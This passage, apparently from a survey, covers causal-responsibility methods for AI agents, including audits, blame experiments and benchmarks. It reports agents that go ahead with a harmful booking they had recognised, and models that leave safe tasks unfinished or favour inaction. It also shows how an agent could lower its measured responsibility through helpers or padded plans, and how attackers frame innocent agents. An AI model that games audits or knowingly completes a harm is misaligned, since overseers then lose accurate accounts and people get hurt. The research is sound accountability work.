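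These methods need someone to name the suspected causes. A third method, also based on integer programming, doesn't. It searches for a cause itself and chooses the one with the highest degree of responsibility. It answered 63 of 67 questions. It handled the model with 8,207 variables in about a minute, but needed over 20 minutes for a version of the key-theft model with 6,600 variables and ran out of memory on one with 7,150. The time and memory needed can therefore depend more on how the variables are connected than on how many there are.

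This third method is a poor way to check an agent's conduct because it stops after finding one cause. In the disabled-backups example, the disk failure and the agent's decision to turn off the backups both have a degree of responsibility of 1, so the solver could return only the disk failure. It can also return an intermediate step, as it did in the broken-bottle example, where it returned Suzy's stone hitting the bottle rather than her throwing it. To find out whether the agent caused a loss, we should use the solver to test whether the agent's own command was a cause.

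All of these translations assume yes/no variables, and reducing a variable to two values can hide a cause. For example, if the model records only whether a disk is full, it can't show that the agent's files filled the disk an hour earlier and so caused a missed backup.

### Tree search and sampling

The solvers also require us to know the context, which we often don't when a team of agents acts over time. Each agent may also have many options at every step. Five agents that each make ten moves, with three options per move, have about 7 × 10²³ possible combinations of moves.

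Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2023), in *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs*, estimate degrees of responsibility within a fixed computing budget. The long name in the title refers to a standard model of agents that act together while each sees only part of the situation, such as warehouse robots or a network of traffic lights. Their method is a form of Monte Carlo tree search, which explores a tree of possibilities by repeating four steps:

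1. Follow the branches that have looked most promising so far, while sometimes trying neglected ones.
2. Add a new possibility to the tree.
3. Simulate what would have happened.
4. Use the result to update how promising each branch on the way looks.

The search looks for small sets of actions where the outcome would have changed if the agents had acted differently. It skips branches that the definition of causation or the responsibility formula rules out. In tests on three card games played in teams, including Spades and Euchre, it almost always came closer to the correct degrees of responsibility than random search or trying the sets one by one.

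This kind of search can miss a cause that appears only when several unpromising changes are combined. Each agent's degree of responsibility is the highest value over all causes, so an unfinished search may underestimate it but can't overestimate it, as long as the causes found so far contain no unnecessary events. An agent with a degree of 0 in an unfinished search may therefore still bear some responsibility.

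When the context is unknown, Triantafyllou and Radanovic draw possible contexts at random, giving more weight to those that fit the record better. They calculate each agent's degree of responsibility in every sampled context and average the results. They also find that if very different contexts fit the record equally well, even unlimited computing power may not produce a good estimate. In that case, a company may improve the estimate more by keeping better logs than by using faster computers.

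An agent that uses sampling before it acts can also miss rare events. Suppose a disk has a 1 in 200 chance of failing while its backups are off. If the agent simulates 100 random contexts, there is a 61% chance that the disk fails in none of them, and turning off the backups then looks harmless. It takes about 600 samples to reduce that chance to 5%. The agent should deliberately simulate the disk failure and multiply the harm by 1/200, but this works only for dangers that someone has thought to list.

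We can also sample subplans. If a plan destroys a file by deleting both copies, a random subplan leaves out both deletions a quarter of the time, so 50 samples will almost certainly expose the harm. But if only one of the 1,048,576 subplans of a 20-action plan avoids the harm, sampling will almost certainly miss that subplan. Another option is to try the smallest changes first. There are only 1,351 ways to remove up to three of 20 actions, but stopping there would also miss any harm that disappears only when we remove four or more.

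### Will the models stay small?

The difficulty of the computation doesn't matter in the standard examples, because their models have only a few variables and a computer can try every possibility. The five models that Ibrahim and colleagues took from the literature on causation have at most five variables each, and so do the four variants of the lost data. A model of a single command that threatens one database may not need many more.

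Real investigations can be much larger. A causal model of the 2002 mid-air collision over Überlingen, Germany, contains 95 variables. That is too many to try every set of them, but the solvers answered each question about the model in under a second. The key-theft model has 36 variables for three suspects and 91 for eight, so each extra suspect adds 11. If agents add variables in the same way, a model of a company that runs hundreds of them could have thousands of variables.

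So the claim is too optimistic about trying every set, but solvers make the practical conclusion reasonable for single actions. The evidence is limited because several of the largest test models were artificial tree structures, and the tests didn't include checks of whole plans. An agent that works on a task for a day may send hundreds of commands, and its plan can be hard to check even if the servers are simple to describe.

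A model can also be small because someone left out variables, such as *WJ* in the early deletion. This is safe unless an omitted variable lies between the action and the harm, in which case the omission can change the verdict.

### When time runs out

An unfinished search can prove that a plan does harm, but not that it is harmless. One subplan that avoids the loss is enough to show that the plan caused it, and anyone can check that subplan with a single simulation. To show that the plan is harmless, the planner must rule out every subplan, one by one or with a solver. Many SAT solvers can produce a proof that no solution exists that a separate program can check, so an auditor does not have to trust the agent that ran the solver.

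If the time limit passes without a result, the agent can either go ahead and risk doing harm, or hold back and risk refusing a harmless task. Under a restriction on what the agent itself does, the agent should hold back, since doing nothing never breaks the restriction. If an unfinished check counted as a pass, an agent could also get a harmful plan through by adding pointless steps. Twenty such steps would increase the number of versions of a five-action plan from 32 to more than 33 million.

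An agent that refuses every long plan is of little use, and an attacker could stop it from working by making its tasks look complicated. Delay can also be harmful, for example when a disk is failing and the agent is still checking its plan to rescue the data. Designers can reduce these problems by making the planner drop steps that don't help reach the goal, and by checking routine procedures in advance. If the agent still can't rule out some harms, it can show them to a person, ask what to do, and carry out only reversible steps in the meantime.

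If a search runs out of time before clearing an agent, that is a good reason to stop the agent from acting, but an investigator reviewing a past event should not treat it as evidence that the agent caused a loss.

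## Assigning responsibility among several agents

In the double deletion, the second agent sends its command whatever the first agent does. More often, agents that share a company's servers watch one another and adjust. To work out what would have happened if one agent had acted differently, we can either keep the others' actions as they were or let the others respond as they normally would, and these two methods can give opposite answers.

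### Freezing an action or letting a policy respond

Take the early deletion and replace the scheduled job with a cleanup agent, which looks at the disk at 10:05 and deletes any data it finds. This rule is the cleanup agent's policy, meaning what it would do in each situation. The agent deleted the data at 10:00, so the cleanup agent finds an empty disk and does nothing. Let *A* be 1 if the agent deletes the data and *D* be 1 if the cleanup agent does:

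*D* = 1 − *A*
*L* = max(*A*, *D*)

| Change | Cleanup agent | *D* | *L* |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (what happened) | Acts on its policy | 0 | 1 |
| *A* ← 0 | Acts on its policy | 1 | 1 |
| *A* ← 0 | Frozen | 0 | 0 |

The agent's deletion fails the but-for test because the test lets the policy respond. To save the data, we must also keep the cleanup agent from acting. The but-for cause is therefore the agent's deletion together with the cleanup agent's inaction, which is odd because that inaction harmed nobody. Under the modified definition, we hold *D* fixed at 0, so the deletion is a cause by itself.

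Freezing can also give an odd answer. Suppose the company's data fill two disks, and losing either makes all the data useless. A backup agent has room to copy only one disk and chooses disk 1. The cleanup agent, which has to free a disk, takes the backup as a sign that disk 1 is in use and wipes disk 2. If the backup agent had copied disk 2, the cleanup agent would have wiped disk 1, so the data would have been lost either way. But if we freeze the wipe at disk 2 and the backup agent copies disk 2 instead, the data survive. The modified definition therefore counts the backup agent's choice as a cause of the loss.

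This case has the same structure as an example from Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022), in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, in which a bodyguard puts an antidote in the victim's water and an assassin, who is watching, poisons the wine. They object to calling the bodyguard's choice a cause of the death, because the bodyguard had no control over the outcome. Their own definition takes account of what each agent knew when it acted:

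1. Find a but-for cause, that is, a smallest set of actions whose change avoids the outcome when all the other agents follow their policies.
2. Rerun events with that change, and compare what each agent in the set would have known with what it actually knew.
3. Actions whose agents would have known the same things form the cause. The other actions are only circumstances that we hold fixed.

| Case | But-for test | Modified definition | Triantafyllou and colleagues |
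|---|---|---|---|
| Cleanup agent would have deleted any remaining data | Agent's deletion together with cleanup agent's inaction | Agent's deletion | Agent's deletion |
| Cleanup agent wipes the disk without a backup | The wipe | The wipe, and also the choice of disk to back up | The wipe |

In the first case, the cleanup agent would have found data on the disk, so its inaction is a circumstance. In the second, changing only the wipe saves the data, so the set does not include the backup agent's choice.

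Ranking situations by normality would not fix the two-disk case. Given the cleanup agent's policy, wiping the backed-up disk is less normal than what happened. If we exclude such situations, we clear both the backup agent and the cleanup agent, and the loss has no cause.

The new definition by Triantafyllou and colleagues allows us to freeze only agents' actions. If we treat the scheduled job in the original early deletion as part of the environment, we can't hold its wipe at 0, and the deletion again fails to count as a cause. To count it, an investigator would have to model the job as an agent. The definition also requires us to know each agent's policy. A log shows what the cleanup agent did with an empty disk, but an engineer may have to rerun the agent to learn what it would have done with a full one.

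### How an agent can lower its own degree

For an agent that takes several actions, the newer count of responsibility becomes *m*/*k*, where *k* is still the number of actions in the cause plus the number of frozen actions, and *m* is the number of actions in the cause that the agent took. We use the cause that gives the highest value. When the cleanup agent stands ready, the agent that deleted the data has a degree of responsibility of 1/2.

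Suppose there is no cleanup agent, but the agent itself checks the disk at 10:05 and would delete anything it had missed. We must freeze that check to show that the first deletion mattered, so the agent's degree is still 1/2. An agent that deletes once and never checks has a degree of 1. The more determined agent therefore gets the lower degree, and with ten checks its degree would fall to 1/11.

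Triantafyllou and colleagues prevent this by leaving an agent's own frozen actions out of *k*, which returns the degree to 1 however many checks the agent plans. The agent could still lower its degree by asking a helper to do the second check, because the frozen action would then belong to the helper. As with an agent that starts copies of itself, the model should include the request as one of the agent's actions. If the agent had neither deleted the data nor sent the request, the data would have survived with no actions frozen. Both actions are the agent's own, so its degree is 2/2 = 1.

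### Testing the definitions in a card game

Triantafyllou and colleagues compared the three definitions in a simulated team version of the card game Goofspiel. Four players each hold cards numbered 1 to *N*. In every round a prize card appears, each player plays one card, and the team with the higher total wins points equal to the prize. The two agents under study followed fixed rules, while their opponents played partly at random. The researchers analysed 250 games that the agents failed to win, 50 for each *N* from 4 to 8, and searched for causes with at most four changed or frozen actions.

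The outcome of even a short game can have many causes. In one game where each player had five cards, every player matched every prize and the result was 0–0. Under the new definition, there were 19 combinations of a cause, an alternative and a set of frozen actions that would have won the game for the agents.

The two agents have six cards each and take 12 actions in a game. In at least half of these games, the modified definition counted two or more actions as parts of causes even though the agents would have known something different when they took them, and the but-for test counted three or more such actions. In most games, the modified definition also accepted at least four causes that involved more actions than necessary, as the backup agent's choice does.

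When these verdicts were corrected, the largest combined change in the agents' degrees in any game was between 50% and 112%, depending on the formula for the degree. With the *m*/*k* formula, removing the causes that involved unnecessary actions changed the degrees in only one of the 250 games. The simulation measures only how often the definitions disagree, so it gives no independent reason to prefer the new one.

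### Agents that weigh reward against responsibility

An agent that expects to be held responsible may choose a different policy. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, published in May 2026, builds this into the agents' goals. Its rule for the responsibility of agent *i*, among *n* agents, is the Shapley value:

*D*ᵢ = Σ [|*J*|! (*n* − |*J*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*J* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*J*)]

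The sum covers every group *J* of the other agents. The term *v*(*J*) is the probability that the bad outcome happens when the members of *J* keep to their chosen strategies and everyone else does their best to prevent it. The fraction is the share of all orders in which the agents can join where exactly the members of *J* come before agent *i*. The agents' degrees of responsibility add up to the part of the outcome's probability that they could have avoided together. With two agents, the rule averages two differences, which gave 0.64 and 0.24 for the two cars that failed to brake.

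The rule assigns responsibility based on agents' strategies rather than on what actually happened. For the agent that deletes at 10:00 and the cleanup agent that would have deleted at 10:05, either policy guarantees the loss, so *v* is 1 for each agent alone and for both together, and 0 when neither is included. Each agent's degree of responsibility is 1/2 × (1 − 0) + 1/2 × (1 − 1) = 1/2, although the cleanup agent deleted nothing. This makes the rule a poor guide to who caused a loss that has already happened, but a reasonable one for choosing policies beforehand.

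Each agent chooses the policy that maximises its expected reward minus λ*D*ᵢ, where λ sets how heavily the agent weighs responsibility. The paper looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own. In its example, the first car receives 3 for braking and 2 for not braking, the second receives 1 for braking and 3 for not braking, and a crash reduces their rewards by 3 and 1 respectively. With λ = 10, the paper computes an equilibrium in which the first car brakes with probability 0.42 and the second with probability 0.625.

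However, the formulas behind this equilibrium give both cars a degree of 0 when neither brakes, which contradicts the paper's figures of 0.64 and 0.24. If we apply the allocation rule and the stated rewards throughout, the first car always brakes and the second never does. The second car gains 2 by not braking. When the first car brakes, the second car's not braking raises the probability of a crash by only 0.08, so with λ = 10 its responsibility penalty is 10 × 0.08 = 0.8. It brakes only if λ is above 24. As with a penalty on expected harm, an agent will accept responsibility if the reward is large enough.

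### When nobody could have prevented the outcome

Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Higher-Order Responsibility*, count an agent as responsible only if it had an action that would have prevented the outcome whatever the others did. Under this stricter test, a bad outcome can occur without anyone being responsible, which they call a responsibility gap. Suppose factories A and B each hold 20 kg of a pollutant, and 15 kg is enough to kill the fish in a river. If they decide at the same time, neither can guarantee that the fish will live, because the other might dump its pollutant, so neither is responsible if the fish die.

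Part of the gap exists because the definition is strict. If only factory A dumps its pollutant, the fish would have lived had A not done so, so A is a but-for cause with a degree of responsibility of 1. The case still falls into the gap because factory B could have killed the fish instead. If both factories dump, the modified definition gives each a degree of 1/2, as in the double deletion.

The gap shrinks if the factories decide in turn, with B seeing what A has done before it chooses. If A holds back and B dumps, B is responsible, since it could have saved the fish. If A dumps, the fish die whatever B does, and no one is responsible for the deaths. But A could have avoided this situation by holding back, since then either the fish would have lived or B would have been responsible. A therefore has second-order responsibility, meaning it is responsible for the fact that nobody is responsible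 for the deaths.

A third factory, C, can create a gap at the second order too. If A dumps first, neither B nor C can restore anyone's responsibility, so A is responsible only at the third order. Jiang and Naumov prove that if *n* agents each act once, in turn, and some combination of their actions would have avoided the outcome, someone is responsible at order *n* or lower. Checking whether fewer orders are enough gets harder with each order, because each one adds two more layers of choices and responses.

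The main alternative is to hold a group responsible. Suppose A holds back, B dumps and then C dumps. No factory alone could have guaranteed that the fish survived, but B and C could have done so by agreeing to hold back, so they are the smallest responsible group. Jiang and Naumov worry that members of such a group will blame one another. Under second-order responsibility, B is responsible, because if B had held back, C would have been responsible for any deaths.

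The disadvantage is that C is not responsible at any order, even though it also dumped its pollutant. By the same reasoning, an agent that saw another agent's delete command already running could add its own without being held responsible. Higher-order responsibility is therefore more useful for designing a procedure than for judging everyone who took part. For instance, a company could let only one agent at a time change a shared database and show each agent what the previous one did.

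### Auditing a team of agents

Audita, the auditing system that Du and Chen published in August 2026, combines causal tests with a register of duties. Agents sign every message, list the earlier messages they acted on, and state the effect they intend. After an accident, the audit works as follows:

1. Check whether each message's intended effect happened and contributed to the harmful state. Drop any message whose effect never arrived.
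2. Give each required but missing intervention, such as a halt that a supervisor never sent, its own variable.
3. Grade the remaining candidates with the modified definition and the newer count of responsibility.
4. Rerun events without each proposed cause, and report it only if the risk of the outcome falls by a set amount.
5. Find an agent culpable only if it has a degree above 0 and also broke one of its registered duties.

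In the case of the uncancelled job, the causal model includes a variable for an agent's silence only if that agent had a duty to check scheduled deletions. That agent and the job's author each have a degree of responsibility of 1. If the author followed the rules, only the silent agent is culpable.

In the early deletion case, step 1 drops the scheduled job because it wiped nothing. But if the job runs during the rerun in step 4, the data disappear anyway, and the audit would not report the agent's command. The rerun must therefore leave the job out too. Audita's published tests of preemption do not show whether it handles this problem. In those tests, a supervisor halts one dangerous command and a later command causes the accident, so removing the later command is enough to prevent the accident.

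Du and Chen tested Audita by introducing faults in a team of language models that solved school maths problems. The team had a planner, three solvers, an aggregator and a verifier. They measured error as the total difference between the reported and correct degrees of responsibility. They also built CulpaBench, a set of more than 1,000 simulated accidents in a robot facility. The table gives the average errors, and its CulpaBench column covers five types of accident.

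| Method | Maths team | CulpaBench |
|---|---|---|
| Audita | 0.170 | 0.000 |
| Audita without duties | 0.408 | 0.367 |
| Shapley values | 0.223 | 0.452 |
| Removing one message at a time | 0.408 | 0.433 |
| Language model as judge | 0.589 | 0.303 |
| Anomaly detector | Not tested | 0.900 |

A version of Audita without access to the correct answers to the maths problems did slightly better, with an error of 0.159. In 300 accidents that no agent had caused, Audita blamed no agent, while the language-model judge blamed one every time, even though the prompt offered "NONE" as an answer. The judge was Qwen2.5-72B, a much weaker model than those available now.

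CulpaBench's correct degrees of responsibility come from the same definition that Audita uses, restricted to agents that broke a duty. Because separate code computed them, Audita's perfect score shows that it applies the definition accurately, but not that the definition is right. A Shapley value could hardly match these degrees, since it was not designed to measure them. When Du and Chen kept the causal facts fixed and changed only the duties, the finding of who was culpable changed in 69.8% of cases.

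The tests also give some evidence about how often agents cause harm jointly. In the maths team, a solver and the aggregator shared responsibility for 138 of 145 failures, because the aggregator would have caught the solver's mistake if it had done its duty. Lyu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *CAM*, found joint effects in teams of agents that write software. In 78.8% of cases, the choice of programming language affected whether the program was correct only when they changed something else as well. Overdetermination, where each of several causes is sufficient alone, may be rarer. Du and Chen collected 42 public records of robot accidents as a basis for CulpaBench, and none of them involved it. Eleven involved a missing safeguard that someone had a duty to provide.

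An attacker can make an innocent agent appear responsible for harm by sending a harmful command whenever that agent's routine message arrives. Without the message there would have been no harm, so the innocent agent is a but-for cause with a degree of responsibility of 1. Du and Chen simulated this attack and a similar one in 600 incidents, and the innocent agent's degree rose to 1 every time. Audita never classified that agent as culpable, because the agent had broken no duty. It also traced the manipulation by replacing the attacker's conduct with the attacker's declared normal policy and checking whether the innocent agent's message still determined the outcome.

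These protections depend on the record. When the researchers moved 31% of the agents' coordination to channels that Audita did not record, it missed 15.7% of the responsibility but did not wrongly blame any agent. On a separate set of 184 old logs that nobody could rerun, a reduced version of Audita named the right agent 41% of the time, no better than language-model judges, which scored 41% to 51%. Audit time also roughly doubles with each extra candidate, from about one second for 8 candidates to 62 seconds for 14.

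### Dividing liability among faulty components

A company that pays for an accident may want to recover the cost from the suppliers of the faulty parts. In *Causal Liability in Autonomous Systems*, Aryan, Chockler and Mousavi propose rules that manufacturers could write into their contracts. Each component has a specification, which defines the output it should give for each input. To test whether a component caused a failure, we replace it with a version that meets its specification and run the system again. A cause is a smallest set of components whose repair would have prevented the failure.

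In one example, an emergency brake's controller multiplies the readings for speed and closeness to an obstacle, then adds 1. The true values are 80 and 4, but the speedometer reads 10 too high and the radar 1 too high.

| Repaired component | Braking force |
|---|---|
| None | 90 × 5 + 1 = 451 |
| Speedometer | 80 × 5 + 1 = 401 |
| Radar | 90 × 4 + 1 = 361 |
| Both | 80 × 4 + 1 = 321 |

If any force above 410 counts as a failure, either repair is enough, so each component is a cause. With a limit of 380, only the radar is a cause. With a limit of 350, we must repair both, so the two together are the cause. Aryan and colleagues also measure how serious a failure is by how far the system would have to move to leave the failure region. They say their approach generalises the harm measure that Chockler developed with Beckers and Halpern.

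Shapley values would divide the excess force of 130 directly. With only the speedometer at fault, the force is 40 too high, and with only the radar at fault, it is 80 too high. Averaging over the two orders in which the faults could appear assigns 45 to the speedometer and 85 to the radar. Aryan and colleagues object that earlier proposals to divide liability by Shapley values include no method for measuring a component's contribution to the failure. Computing the values exactly also takes exponential time in general, while they report that their own method takes polynomial time. The number of repairs to test depends on how many faults act together. If no cause contains more than two components, we need to test only 210 of the more than a million possible repairs to a system with 20 components.

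Their method uses the but-for test, partly for speed, although they say it could work with other definitions of causation. The choice of definition would matter for the lost data. Under the but-for test, if outside factors are enough to produce a failure, no component is a cause and every supplier's liability is zero. The developer of the agent that deleted the data at 10:00 would therefore owe nothing, because a scheduled job outside the agent would have wiped the data at 10:05.

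A company would also need a specification for each agent. For a radar this is simple, because its reading should match the true distance. An agent told to "keep the servers tidy" has no single correct output, so the company and the agent's developer could each propose a replacement that puts the liability on the other.

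## Checking the verdicts against human judgement and language-model agents

The researchers who designed these tests mostly checked them against their own intuitions about short stories, such as Suzy's stone or Batman's golf clubs. Psychologists have asked larger groups of people similar questions. The formal measures predict people's answers fairly well in simple team games, but less well when one of the parties is a machine.

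### Blame in a losing team

In *Spreading the blame*, Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2010) ran the first experimental test of Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility. Sixty-nine participants each played ten rounds of a game with three computer players. In every round, the players counted the triangles in a complicated diagram, and the participant then rated each player's responsibility for the team's win or loss on a scale from 0 to 10.

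The rule for losing differed between three groups of participants. In the first group, the team lost if the players' errors added up to more than 6; in the second, if any player was off by more than 2; and in the third, if no player got the exact number. The next table shows a loss under the second rule, with the ratings that three theories predict.

| Theory | John (off by 4) | Toby (off by 3) | Mark (off by 2) | Kathy (off by 1) |
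|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of error | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| But-for test | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Degree of responsibility | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

John and Toby each did badly enough that either one's performance alone would have lost the round, so the loss has the same structure as the double deletion. Across all rounds, the median correlation with participants' ratings was 0.61 for the degree of responsibility, 0.46 for the but-for test and 0.42 for the size of the error. The degree of responsibility was the best fit to the ratings of 52 participants, the size of the error was the best fit for the other 17, and the but-for test was the best fit for none.

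The experiment can't distinguish between the older and newer ways of counting. No player's answer depended on another's, so freezing an answer changes nothing and both ways give the same numbers.

A game from Zultan, Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2012), in *Finding fault*, could separate the definitions. The team wins if C and D both succeed and at least one of A and B does. Suppose A fails and the team loses. A's degree of responsibility depends on who else succeeded:

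| Who succeeded | Original definition | Modified definition |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Only C | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Only B | 1/4 | 0 |

If B succeeded, A's failure made no difference, because the team needed only one of them. The original definition still lets us consider a case where B failed while C and D succeeded, in which A would have mattered. Participants blamed A less when B had succeeded than when C had. Both definitions predict this, but a rule that splits blame equally among those who failed does not, since three players failed each time. The definitions differ on whether A's blame should fall to 0. Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2013), in *Attributing Responsibility*, point out that people sometimes hold individuals responsible even when their contribution made no relevant difference, so the original definition may describe people's judgements better here, even if its verdict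 is harder to defend.

People's judgements also differ from the measure in a way that no version of the definition predicts. In *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals*, Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan (2013) asked 40 people about teams in which all four players failed. If one success would have been enough to win, each failure was a but-for cause of the loss, so its degree of responsibility is 1. If all four players had to succeed, each failure has a degree of only 1/4. Participants nevertheless held a player more responsible when all four had to succeed.

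Lagnado and colleagues explain this by how critical a player seems before the game starts. A is essential to a team that needs everyone to succeed, but not to one that needs only one success. The degree of responsibility alone correlated with the ratings at 0.77, and adding criticality raised the correlation to 0.90. But criticality combined with the plain but-for test reached 0.89, so most of the improvement came from criticality. The best evidence for a graded measure comes from cases in which A was equally critical. A's average rating, out of 100, was 48 when two other results had to change before A's mattered, 58 when one had to, and 82 or 90 when none did.

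By the same reasoning, people would probably blame a lone agent that failed to cancel a job more than each of a hundred agents that all failed to cancel it, even though each of the hundred also has a degree of responsibility of 1.

### Users, AI systems and developers

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, told participants about an AI system that hacked bank accounts after an exchange with a user. In one version, the user ordered the hacking. In another, the user asked only for money and the AI chose the method. In the third, the AI also chose the goal, because it wanted influence. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how far each party caused the losses, and how likely the losses would have been without that party.

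| Who chose | AI as cause | User as cause | Likelihood without the AI | Likelihood without the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User chose goal and method | 62 | 82 | 22 | 24 |
| User chose goal, AI chose method | 80 | 51 | 19 | 41 |
| AI chose goal and method | 78 | 48 | 29 | 48 |

If the hacking needed both the user's message and the AI's action, both are but-for causes with a degree of 1, regardless of who chose the method. The first row is the hardest for the formal tests to match, because participants considered the two parties about equally necessary but rated the user 20 points higher as a cause. In the other rows, they thought the losses fairly likely even without the user, so part of the gap there may come from the causal model they had in mind.

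When Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that an AI ordered the hacking and a human carried it out, participants rated the human at about 83 and the AI at about 57. So when both parties knowingly took part, people saw the human as the main cause in either role. A causal model would have the same equations after the swap and would give the same verdict. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see an AI under orders as less autonomous than a human under orders.

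People's causal ratings also depend on how the story divides up the AI. In a further study, the AI consisted of a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. In the version where the user asked only for money, the user's causal rating fell from 51 to 25, though the user had done the same thing, whereas adding a step to a chain leaves the formal degree at 1. Adding a negligent developer to the story also lowered the user's ratings but hardly changed the AI's.

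### Is agreement with people evidence that a test is right?

Agreement with human judgement is evidence that the test captures what people mean by "cause". That matters for a rule such as "do no harm", because the people who rely on an agent will expect the words to have their ordinary meaning. Carro and Lagnado add that legal decisions about causation often rest on common sense. Hardly anyone would accept a definition that made Billy's throw the cause of the broken bottle.

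Agreement with human judgement can't show that a verdict is fair. Participants rated a human and an AI differently for the same act, and few companies would want an audit to do that. Du and Chen argue that an audit must not be swayed, as people are, by how critical or salient a contributor seems. Including criticality raised the correlation from 0.77 to 0.90, so on their view the model that best predicts people's judgements would be less suitable for an audit.

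One defence of criticality is that a player the team can't do without plausibly has a stronger duty to try. Lagnado and colleagues connect criticality with responsibilities of this kind, which someone has before anything happens. A company could recognise this duty by assigning it openly, as Audita's register does, without letting an auditor's impression of each agent affect the numbers.

There are also few reliable human judgements to compare the verdicts with outside simple cases. Lagnado and colleagues accept a criticism from Glymour and others that philosophers have based their definitions on intuitions about a very small subset of the possible causal structures. Nobody has a reliable intuition about a model with a thousand variables, so the best available check for such a model is whether the test follows from principles that worked in small models.

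### How language models judge cause and blame

A language model normally decides what to do without writing down equations, so its verdicts about harm come from learned patterns. *Synergizing Large Language Models and Theory for Human-like Causal Reasoning* (Zhang, Cong and colleagues, 2025) compared such verdicts with people's majority answers on 1,093 short stories. Seven models, released between 2023 and early 2025, gave the majority answer 59% to 65% of the time. Four people who tried a sample of 100 stories averaged 66%, so the models agreed with the majority about as often as a typical individual did.

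Agreement rose to between 65% and 72% when Zhang and colleagues had the models list the events, judge whether each was an actual cause under the modified definition, consider norms and intentions, and then apply fixed rules. The highest-scoring model, GPT-4, seems to have relied mainly on whether an event was necessary for the outcome, which is something like the but-for test.

One of the stories is a problem for theories that count an omission as a cause only if there was a duty to act. Janet forgets to oil a machine, which is her job. Kate, who works in another department and isn't responsible for oiling it, notices but does nothing, and the machine breaks down. The benchmark still labels Kate's omission a cause. A model trained to match such answers would hold an agent responsible for the uncancelled job whenever the agent had noticed it.

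Newer models still differ from people on degrees of responsibility. Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, tested 32 models on 7,639 questions that asked whether someone's responsibility or blame was high, medium, low or absent. The best model, Grok 4.3, matched the answers of two psychologists 58% of the time. Most models were more accurate on responsibility than on blame, but better at ranking people by blame than by responsibility.

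Yu and colleagues also examined the internal activity of five small models. They found directions in that activity that corresponded to five factors, including intention and duty, and shifted the activity along them. Shifting intention or duty changed the verdict in the way psychological theory predicts in all five models. Shifting whether the person could have prevented the outcome had the fewest reliable effects. That factor is the closest of the five to the but-for test, so these models' verdicts may depend little on what difference the person could have made.

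*The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) compares how language models and people judge patients whose smoking, drinking or other habits harmed their health. The models agreed with people on whether the patients were responsible for the behaviour, but were much less likely to judge the patients at fault.

### Do models favour inaction?

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) found that models preferred inaction in moral dilemmas more strongly than people did. Most models also tended to answer "no", so their advice could flip when the researchers reworded the question. An earlier version of the paper, *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, traces both tendencies to the fine-tuning that turns a raw language model into a chatbot.

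Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, measured the preference with pairs of questions. In one pair, about a badly injured deer, the first question is whether to tell a friend to put it down, and the second is whether to stop a friend who is about to. A model that answers "no" to both lets the deer suffer in one case and die in the other. Lee and colleagues call this omission bias. Across eight models and 218 pairs, the rate of omission bias ranged from 6% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55% for Gemma 3 12B. The researchers had picked scenarios on which moral theories disagree. The rate was 30% on those scenarios, compared with about 17% on random samples from the full set of 657. The models tested were also well behind current ones.

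Calling this a bias assumes that only the outcome should matter. An agent under a restriction against doing harm could consistently answer "no" to both questions, because doing nothing never breaches the restriction. But a model that tends to say "no" would give the same two answers without following any principle, and Lee and colleagues' pairs can't be used to distinguish the two. Cheung and colleagues' finding about rewording is therefore more worrying. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that even relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could change a model's moral judgement, whereas the verdict of a formal test doesn't depend on the labels.

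### Recognising a harm and doing it anyway

A correct verdict prevents harm only if it controls the agent's actions. In *SEAM*, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2026) gave agents ordinary office tasks on simulated computers. In one task, a colleague asks for a spa session for Mei Lin. One page shows that the session is in a 40 °C hot tub, and another shows that she is 22 weeks pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C. Neither page is alarming on its own, and nobody is trying to trick the agent.

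The causal test here is easy. Write *Exposed* for whether the booking would put her in water that is too hot for her:

*Exposed* = min(*Advised*, *Hot*, *Booked*)

All three are 1 if the agent confirms. If it does nothing, *Booked* and *Exposed* are both 0, so confirming is a but-for cause.

Ten configurations of Qwen, DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi models confirmed such bookings in 17.5% to 91.6% of runs. The range fell to 1.1% to 22.0% when one sentence in the user's instruction stated the danger. The agents had almost always opened the page with the crucial fact. When Zhou and colleagues showed the same pages to models with reasoning turned on and asked whether to go ahead, the answer was to stop in 90% to 97% of the harmful cases. Yet as agents, these models carried out 18% to 51% of the harms, and in more than four-fifths of those their answer had been to stop. In over 80% of its harmful runs,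 one DeepSeek model wrote down the conflict before confirming.

Claude Opus 5, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol did much better, making harmful bookings in at most 3.6% of runs. This was partly because they left many tasks unfinished. Three of their five configurations finished only 24% to 66% of the matching tasks in which the booking was safe.

Asking the agent to run a causal test is therefore not enough. Zhou and colleagues paused one DeepSeek model on the final page and asked it whether the action should go ahead. This reduced harmful confirmations by only about 5 percentage points without reasoning and 12 with it, largely because the model no longer used facts from earlier emails. A designer would do better to give a separate checker all the relevant pages and let it block the booking. Such a checker would also block some safe bookings, since the models with reasoning objected to 9%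 to 15% of them.

### Causal language in the developers' rules

In its January 2026 constitution, Anthropic asks its model Claude to weigh causal factors when a request could lead to harm, including how much Claude's help adds to what is freely available and whether Claude would be a direct contributor or a distant cause. Anthropic holds Claude to a higher standard for direct harms than for harms that happen through someone else's free choice. It also wants Claude to take special responsibility for not causing harm itself, and puts limits on Claude stepping in unasked to prevent other harms.

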